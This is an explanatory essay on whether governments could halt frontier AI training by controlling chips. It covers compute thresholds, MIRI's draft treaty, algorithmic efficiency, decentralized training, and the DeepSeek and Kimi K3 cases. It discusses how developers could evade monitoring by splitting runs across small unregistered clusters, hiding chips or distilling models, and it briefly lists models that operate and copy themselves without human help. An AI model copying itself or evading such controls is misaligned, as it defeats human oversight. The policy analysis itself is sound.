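# Algorithmic efficiency, decentralized training and the power to halt AI by controlling chips

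## How control of computing power could halt AI training

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which only a few firms can make and which use a lot of electricity. Several proposals would therefore have governments halt the training of AI models above an agreed limit by controlling these chips and the sites that hold them. Two trends may weaken governments' ability to enforce such a halt. Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and new training methods let developers spread the work across distant sites. Supporters and critics of a halt disagree about how much of this ability governments will keep, and for how long.

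### What training takes

A large language model consists of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) over trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software reinforces whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the Claude developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

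Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per weight per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, thirty billion times less than its training. Serving millions of users takes a lot of computation in total, but each copy of a model runs on modest hardware. A halt on training could therefore leave existing AI services in place, but it would also do little about a dangerous model that someone had already trained. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) conclude in *Technical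 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments would have to restrict inference in that case.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much compute AI models take, counts only a model's final run as its training compute, leaving out earlier experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more when experiments are included. A limit on the size of single runs would still allow small experiments, which are part of how researchers find better algorithms.

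### Why chips give governments a lever

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that favors a halt, treat compute as the main point of intervention because governments can withhold chips, count them and look for the buildings that house them. Algorithms are harder to control because researchers can carry them from one company to another in their heads.

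The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that high-end chips require. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide stop, estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this chain. The bottlenecks are hardly disputed, but the time estimate is a guess, and the writers call their proposals first drafts.

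Researchers can already make a rough inventory of the world's AI compute, even without a treaty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a register complete in January would miss more than two thirds of the world's capacity by the following January if nobody updated it.

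Large sites are also easy to see. One AI chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines to match. Satellites can detect the buildings and the heat they give off. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It estimates that a site with its own diesel generators would still need about one tanker truck of fuel a day for every 10,000 chips. It also says that states could probably find every relevant data center so long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

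Finding chips is easier than knowing what they are being used for. Barnett and colleagues grade each tool for a halt by technical readiness. They see no technical hurdle to tracking shipments or periodically inspecting data centers. They give their lowest grade, for tools without working prototypes, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. A halt that began soon would therefore have to rely more on inspectors than on such chips.

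### The training limit and the registration size

Any halt of this kind needs two thresholds. The training limit is the amount of compute above which a training run is banned or must be approved. The registration size is the size above which a chip cluster's owner must declare it and accept monitoring. A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can work on one job. The registration size is easier to check than the training limit, because inspectors can count equipment but outsiders cannot easily observe a training run.

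One example is the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. The treaty, meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is any hardware with the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One standard server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips would exceed the limit, at roughly 18 H100-equivalents.

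Scher and colleagues deliberately set these numbers low, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities and that a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Their limit would rule out training runs as large as those behind models that the public can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers train ever more capable models within a fixed compute limit.

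Existing laws set much higher thresholds, and for a milder purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies from 10^26 FLOP, and its provisions include incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Neither law forbids a training run because of its size. High thresholds are common in American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

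### From compute to chips

A simple formula connects a training limit to the hardware that could break it:

chips needed = training compute / (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilization an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days therefore takes about 32,500 H100s, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 325.

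Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's rules would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, would need about five years to reach its training limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which approval becomes mandatory, in only 18 days. The registration threshold therefore makes banned runs physically difficult, while the approval rule for smaller runs depends on people obeying it or on someone reporting them.

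Each term in the denominator depends on choices the developer makes. By training for a year instead of 90 days, a developer could reach 10^24 FLOP with only about 80 H100s. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 to longer runs. An H100 also performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train in 8-bit needs roughly half the chips for the same number of FLOP. If a treaty sets a limit in FLOP without specifying the precision of the operations, the number of chips needed to reach that limit can vary by a factor of two, and by more with some newer chips.

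### How large frontier runs are now

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. When a company discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's benchmark scores. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a higher figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for the leading models, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That much compute could repeat the entire training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

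On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which was less than many had assumed. Some took considerably less, and the models below that figure included ones that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

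A developer's account of its own runs is better evidence than an outside estimate, but the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining and called it bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the figure, and guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. So the frontier in late 2026 probably ranges from somewhat below 10^26 FLOP to several times that, with 10^27 as a plausible upper end.

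The table converts these sizes into chips, for a run of 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval required in the MIRI draft | 3 |
| 10^24 | Training limit in the MIRI draft | 325 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,300 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | SB 53; most 2026 Claude models fall below it | 32,500 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 162,000 |

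A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP no longer requires 100,000 chips unless the developer wants to finish in a month, but it is still conspicuous. One of the largest AI data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the 32,500 H100s for a frontier run need about 50 megawatts. The 325 H100s that could reach the MIRI limit need half a megawatt, as much as a few hundred homes, and can't be identified by satellite. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on other ways to find chips, including sales records, mandatory reports, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

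### Two trends, two parts of the formula

An efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the compute needed to train a model to a fixed ability. In the formula, it reduces the training compute, and the number of chips falls in proportion. If the gain is tenfold, an ability that once required 10^24 FLOP requires only 10^23, which 32 H100s can supply in 90 days, or 16 in half a year. A cluster small enough to escape registration could then train a model with the abilities the treaty was meant to prevent, without exceeding the training limit. Governments could respond by lowering both the registration threshold and the training limit, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

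Low-communication training, a family of methods that let groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, does not change the formula. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days still takes at least 325 H100s. However, the registration size assumes that the chips must sit together in one place with very fast links between them. If slow links suffice, 21 clusters of 16 H100s can in principle do the work of one cluster of 325, and a rule based only on the size of each cluster would not require any of them to be registered. A government that tracked every chip from the factory onward would lose much less control, because the total number of chips needed has not fallen.

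The effects multiply. After a tenfold efficiency gain, training a model to the same ability takes about three months on two clusters of 16 H100s linked by an ordinary internet connection.

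## The argument that delay weakens a later halt

A government that is unsure whether it will ever want a halt could wait until the dangers of AI are clearer. Researchers at MIRI answer that by then it may no longer be able to enforce one. The fullest version of their argument comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper that takes its model of a halt from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Barnett doesn't number the steps, but they amount to this:

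1. Governments may later decide that frontier AI has become too dangerous to develop further.
2. To enforce a halt, they would have to control AI chips.
3. The compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.
4. Developers are learning to spread training over smaller and more distant sites.
5. Governments cannot undo these changes once they have happened.
6. Nobody can tell in advance when a halt will stop being possible.

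Barnett concludes that governments should begin tracking and monitoring chips before they know whether they need a halt.

Premises 3 and 4 cover only part of Barnett's concerns. Chips could also spread to more owners than inspectors can find, or a company could train a model so dangerous that stopping further training would no longer be enough. Economies could come to depend so heavily on AI that governments find restraint politically impossible.

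### Building the means before deciding to use them

The first premise is only that governments may want a halt one day. Barnett and Scher (2025) built their "Off Switch and Halt" scenario on this premise in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The "Off Switch" they proposed is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. In the scenario, governments build these means first and use them later, initially for a short pause and then for a moratorium that might last decades.

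Barnett and Scher compare this with three alternatives: a US government project that races to build advanced AI first, continued light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They judge the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that judgment. A reader who disagrees can still want the switch, because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it, and Barnett and Scher expect the same tools to help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI abilities.

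The idea has support outside MIRI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", so that governments and companies can slow down if they get stronger evidence of danger. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Carlsmith agrees with MIRI that frontier AI's reliance on a narrow chip supply gives governments leverage, but doubts that they could sustain a halt for decades, partly because nobody knows how to verify limits on algorithmic research.

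The second premise is easier to challenge, and Barnett and Scher do so themselves. They write that compute is a useful point of control today, but that "this is not guaranteed in the future". They ask what else governments could control, such as the people able to advance the field, and report that very little work exists on the question. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. If governments could stop progress by restricting those researchers alone, the falling need for compute would matter much less. But Scher and colleagues expect that more compute alone would still bring progress, so their draft limits both compute and researchers.

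### Why training is the point to control

Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would focus on preventing the training of dangerous new models, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. The weights of the largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold such a model.

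Governments could not solve this by ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model. Ordinary training creates many copies, because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and repeatedly saves its weights. A developer might destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone could still recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, and the developer would be best placed to do so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights leaked or the developer published them, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

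Scher and colleagues already make this concession for older models. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. Their draft lets people keep these models and bans only further training of them that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, to include those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, those that could substantially help to build such a model, and those that could be modified to do either. Models that automate AI research are especially important here because they could discover better algorithms through inference alone, which would reduce the compute needed to train their successors even during a halt on large training runs.

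Barnett lets people keep running today's models on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Under Barnett's broad definition, that assumption is false if one of them can already give substantial help in building a dangerous successor. A halt on training alone would then be too weak. Governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters, and Barnett thinks this may prove prohibitively difficult.

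### The yearly tightening

Scher and colleagues explain with a simple calculation why falling compute needs would wear down a halt. They take from earlier research the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The number of chips needed falls in proportion, so to keep the same assurance about what unmonitored clusters can produce, governments must cut the registration size threefold each year:

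registration size after t years = 16 H100s / 3^t

The training limit has to fall at the same rate. The table shows the calculation for the draft treaty's numbers, again assuming 90-day runs at 40% utilization.

| Years of threefold gains | H100s that match a 10^24 FLOP run of year 0 | Training limit for the same assurance (FLOP) | Registration size for the same assurance (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
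| 0 | 325 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 108 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

If governments kept the registration threshold at 16 H100s, by the third year an unregistered cluster could train a model as capable as the ones the treaty was written to prevent, in under 90 days. If they kept lowering the threshold, they would have to register single H100s after about two and a half years, and by the fourth year the threshold would be roughly the capacity of a high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

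Tightening the limit would also require inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower numbers looked increasingly infeasible, though they accept that 8 might become necessary. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, lowering the limit from 16 to 8 would offset less than eight months of progress.

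Scher and colleagues use this calculation to defend a ban on research during a halt, but it applies equally to the years before the halt, when no ban exists. A treaty that started three years late would have to use the numbers in the fourth row of the table from its first day.

The urgency depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the registration size would fall below one H100 in about eight months, while at 1.5 times it would take almost seven years. The calculation also assumes that the dangerous level of ability is fixed and that small runs benefit from better algorithms as much as large ones do. Critics can challenge either assumption while accepting that algorithms are improving.

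The same problem affects the "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). This system would combine limits built into chips, a record of where chips go, and legal controls on their production and export. The paper predicts that better algorithms will make any fixed training limit out of date, so it recommends that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. That would keep the legal limit current, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller clusters it newly covered.

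Regular revisions to a treaty's thresholds also work best when progress is steady. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

### Smaller sites and untracked chips

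The draft treaty already covers training spread over several places. It counts any chips linked to work on the same job as one cluster, however far apart they are, so owners could not legally avoid registration by pooling several small clusters. But inspectors would have to discover the link before they could enforce this rule.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one developer trains a model across several of its own large data centers, located far apart. In decentralized training, many owners of small sets of chips train one model together over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that both could make training runs harder to detect and shut down, although they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. Barnett uses "distributed training" more loosely, and worries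 most about runs spread over clusters each small enough to escape monitoring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) roughly estimates that if these methods keep scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Threefold efficiency gains would bring single H100s into scope much sooner, in two and a half years, so on these figures better algorithms are the more urgent threat to a halt.

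Untracked chips make both trends more dangerous. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so accounting for 99% of a fast-growing total would not help much. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If inspectors always missed the same share, the missed capacity would grow at that rate too. If the compute needed for a dangerous model also fell by a factor of three each year, the number of such models that the missed chips could train would grow about tenfold a year.

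### What governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the option of a halt, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and gains from running models for longer; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of models that can operate and copy themselves without human help |
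| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the paper gives no scoring method. The line between the top two groups is also unclear, since the text says that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible" while the table puts losing track of chips in the difficult group.

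The top rating for algorithmic progress makes sense, because governments can't make thousands of researchers forget a better method. Methods for distributed training are also knowledge, but their rating is probably lower because governments have more ways to counter them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the registration size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the search to intelligence agencies. Competent adversaries might still escape the traffic checks, and a lower registration size would mean more intrusive monitoring.

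Barnett also identifies which developments make others worse. Better algorithms and distributed training aggravate each other, and either could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model.

An irreversible change does not have to defeat a halt. Governments can't undo a better algorithm, for example, but they can lower thresholds in response. The fifth premise becomes decisive only if they run out of responses, for instance because lowering the thresholds again would cover hardware they can't realistically monitor.

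### No visible point of no return

Governments could postpone most of the work until shortly before that point only if they could see it coming, and Barnett thinks they can't. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a model could start producing dangerous successors by itself. Governments may realize only afterward that they have passed a threshold, so Barnett recommends acting conservatively.

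Al Ramiah and colleagues are more specific and expect that the opportunity will close "possibly within just a few years". They cite a forecast that leading labs could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. But that forecast is about when dangerous models might arrive, and it provides little evidence about when chip controls would stop working.

Barnett's uncertainty also limits the argument. If nobody can locate the point of no return, Barnett cannot show that it is close, or that governments haven't already passed it. Uncertainty alone favors early action only when acting early does much less harm than acting too late. Barnett thinks it does, and describes the drawbacks of the proposed measures as relatively small.

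The time it takes to build monitoring is a more concrete reason to start early. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centers within days or weeks, and their draft allows 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the threshold. They estimate that security features that let inspectors confidently monitor chips remotely would take another two to five years to develop. At threefold gains a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 9-fold to 243-fold in that time. A government that relied on these features would therefore need years of warning, but it could begin much later if it were willing to put inspectors in data centers.

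### Costlier, less certain or impossible

The argument can support three conclusions of different strength, and Barnett's paper contains all of them.

The weakest claim is that a later halt would be more burdensome. It needs the first two premises and only one of the two trends, because either trend would require governments to monitor more owners or search more places. The changes have to last only until the halt begins, and the claim does not depend on whether anyone can see a point of no return. Some of the burdens could be large. Barnett notes that if countries stopped trusting the monitoring of chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end the useful services running on them.

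A stronger conclusion is that a later halt would give less assurance that countries are complying. This follows only if inspectors would miss a growing amount of relevant hardware and extra spending would not make up for it. Suspicion that a rival has hidden chips could bring down a treaty even if no country cheats, because each country will accept limits for long only if it is confident that its rivals are keeping to them. Small clusters are hard to find, so a loss of assurance is plausible well before gaming computers become relevant.

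The strongest conclusion, that a later halt would be infeasible, depends on much stronger assumptions. Efficiency must keep improving until people can train a dangerous model on hardware that governments cannot monitor, such as a single consumer graphics card, which is Barnett's example. Governments must also lack any other effective way to stop development, such as control over researchers. Distributed training alone cannot make a halt infeasible, because it does not reduce the total number of chips needed. Developers would also need enough untracked chips.

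A halt could also become infeasible without either trend. If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model on an ordinary frontier cluster and the weights became public, later limits on training would not contain it. Evidence that efficiency gains are slow, or that distributed training scales badly, would not rebut this part of the argument, which depends on how soon such a model arrives and whether its developer can keep it secure.

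Barnett assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. The case for early monitoring doesn't depend on the strongest one, because a substantial loss of assurance could justify preparation if the preparation is cheap enough.

Barnett proposes measures that stop well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. They would fund ways to tell training from inference, and require developers to report incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' abilities. The United States and China would start sharing information about their large data centers and AI progress. Scher and colleagues would add emergency hotlines between the two governments and ask states not to build secret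 data centers.

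## The argument that large-scale computing will stay decisive

Scher and colleagues base their yearly tightening on what small clusters will be able to train. But better algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, who may stay ahead for as long as they keep training. If they do, governments could manage the worst dangers by overseeing a handful of large developers, even while older abilities spread to everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown were the first to set out this view in full, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They adapted a 2020 model of improvements in data efficiency by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe.

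### Two effects of the same improvement

Pilz and colleagues start from money. A developer spends dollars on training, hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

Here f_h is the number of operations a given sum buys, and f_a is the performance that current algorithms get from those operations. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone.

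Only f_a matters for a limit on training compute, because cheaper chips don't change how many operations a model needs. But as prices fall, more people each year will be able to afford the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep.

Pilz and colleagues expect the developers that spend the most to discover new abilities first, including most of the dangerous ones, because they have the best models at any given time. Their example is GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. They allow for exceptions such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. Watching the largest developers would give no warning of a dangerous specialized biological model trained with that little compute.

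### A hundredfold difference in budget

Suppose that a leader can put 10^26 FLOP into a training run and a follower can put in 10^24, which is the training limit in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that a dangerous ability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms. If both developers get the same threefold efficiency gain each year and neither increases its compute, the leader reaches the ability after 2.1 years and the follower after 6.3. The head start depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the yearly gain:

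head start in years = log(100) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

By the time the follower can train a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP at the outset, the leader can train one that would have taken 10^29 FLOP, so the leader is still a hundredfold ahead.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Leader reaches the ability (years) | Follower reaches it (years) | Head start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
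| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

At sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the head start is little more than a year.

In reality budgets grow, and Pilz and colleagues think this favors the leaders, who have increased their spending fastest and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has since 2020, and the follower's doesn't grow, the leader reaches the ability in ten months and the head start lengthens to 5.4 years. But the follower arrives no later than before, so the head start is longer only because the leader meets the danger sooner, which is a doubtful benefit to a government that isn't ready. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, the head start shrinks to 1.7 years.

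The calculation also depends heavily on how much training compute a dangerous model would need. With threefold annual gains in efficiency, 16 H100s running for 90 days could match today's 10^24 FLOP run after 2.7 years, but a 10^27 FLOP run only after nine. Each further factor of ten adds 2.1 years. The MIRI draft's low limit is a reasonable precaution, but someone who expects danger only well above today's frontier can accept the arithmetic and still think that a registration threshold of 16 H100s would hold for most of a decade without tightening.

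Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the head start to prepare. Large developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, which would give governments some years to act. Governments could use the leaders' models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. The plan depends on the leader noticing a dangerous ability, but some abilities come to light only after many people have used a model. It also depends on the leader keeping the weights private, because the head start ends if the leader publishes them or someone steals them.

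### More sites, but no fewer chips

Decentralized training worries this camp less than algorithmic efficiency does, because a run spread over distant sites still needs as many chips as a run at one site, and usually some extra to make up for the slow links between sites. Anyone training a frontier model must still own or rent a very large number of chips.

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the magazine Transformer, is mostly about what Kryś, Sharma and Egan call distributed training. In it, Heim and Pilz say that only around a dozen companies have data centers that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out chips already know how much each client uses, and if they shared that information, they could still detect a client that divided a run among several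 of them. Connecting large sites would also require a lot of new optical fiber, and the construction would be visible.

This is a good answer for frontier runs but a weaker one for the follower in the example, who needs only 325 H100s. Those chips cost about $10 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and universities can raise. The short list of owners therefore helps governments monitor the leading developers but gives them much less control over the rest. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining, so the need for huge sites and fiber links may weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

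### DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. By then the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China for more than two years. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 described a final training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The report put the run's cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many commentators took this as proof that chip limits don't work, since a company with modest hardware had come close to the American leaders.

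Others saw R1 as the access effect arriving about when the trend predicted, and the numbers mostly support them. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, and R1 took about 4 × 10^24 two years later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to about a ninth in that time, so R1's compute should have been enough for a somewhat better model. R1 was better than GPT-4 at mathematics and coding.

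But being on trend is reassuring only if the aim is to keep a rival behind. DeepSeek followed the American leaders without overtaking them, so it doesn't show that chip limits fail at that aim. A halt has to keep everyone from reaching an ability, so a model that 1,300 H100s could train in 90 days is a problem for it, even if the model was predicted.

The same dispute returned in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot said the model's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) reported that the launch revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach, though analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising.

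The American and British governments then tested K3's hacking abilities and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, senior fellow Chris McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in hacking, and put China's general lag at six to eight months.

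That lag is close to what we would expect from the difference in compute alone. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If each year compute grows fivefold in both countries and algorithms improve threefold, a sevenfold deficit puts China about nine months behind. This is only a rough check, because it uses national totals instead of single training runs and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, it suggests that the performance effect is real but gives a head start of less than a year over a serious national rival, far short of the four years in the example.

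### Moonshot and the November 2026 chip rule

Moonshot also had help, according to the White House, which has stated that the company trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation lets the developer skip some of the computing, and Reuters warned in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that it could undercut the chip restrictions. McGuire replies that distillation covers only part of the training process, and that Chinese companies still depend heavily on American computing power for the rest. In the interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he concluded that they were becoming more reliant on US technology to keep their place.

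A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tests this claim. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in foreign data centers without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

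Over 90 days, 760 H100s could supply about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of what R1 took, so the rule reaches well below the frontier. It also adds up the chips in linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the hardware between them. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

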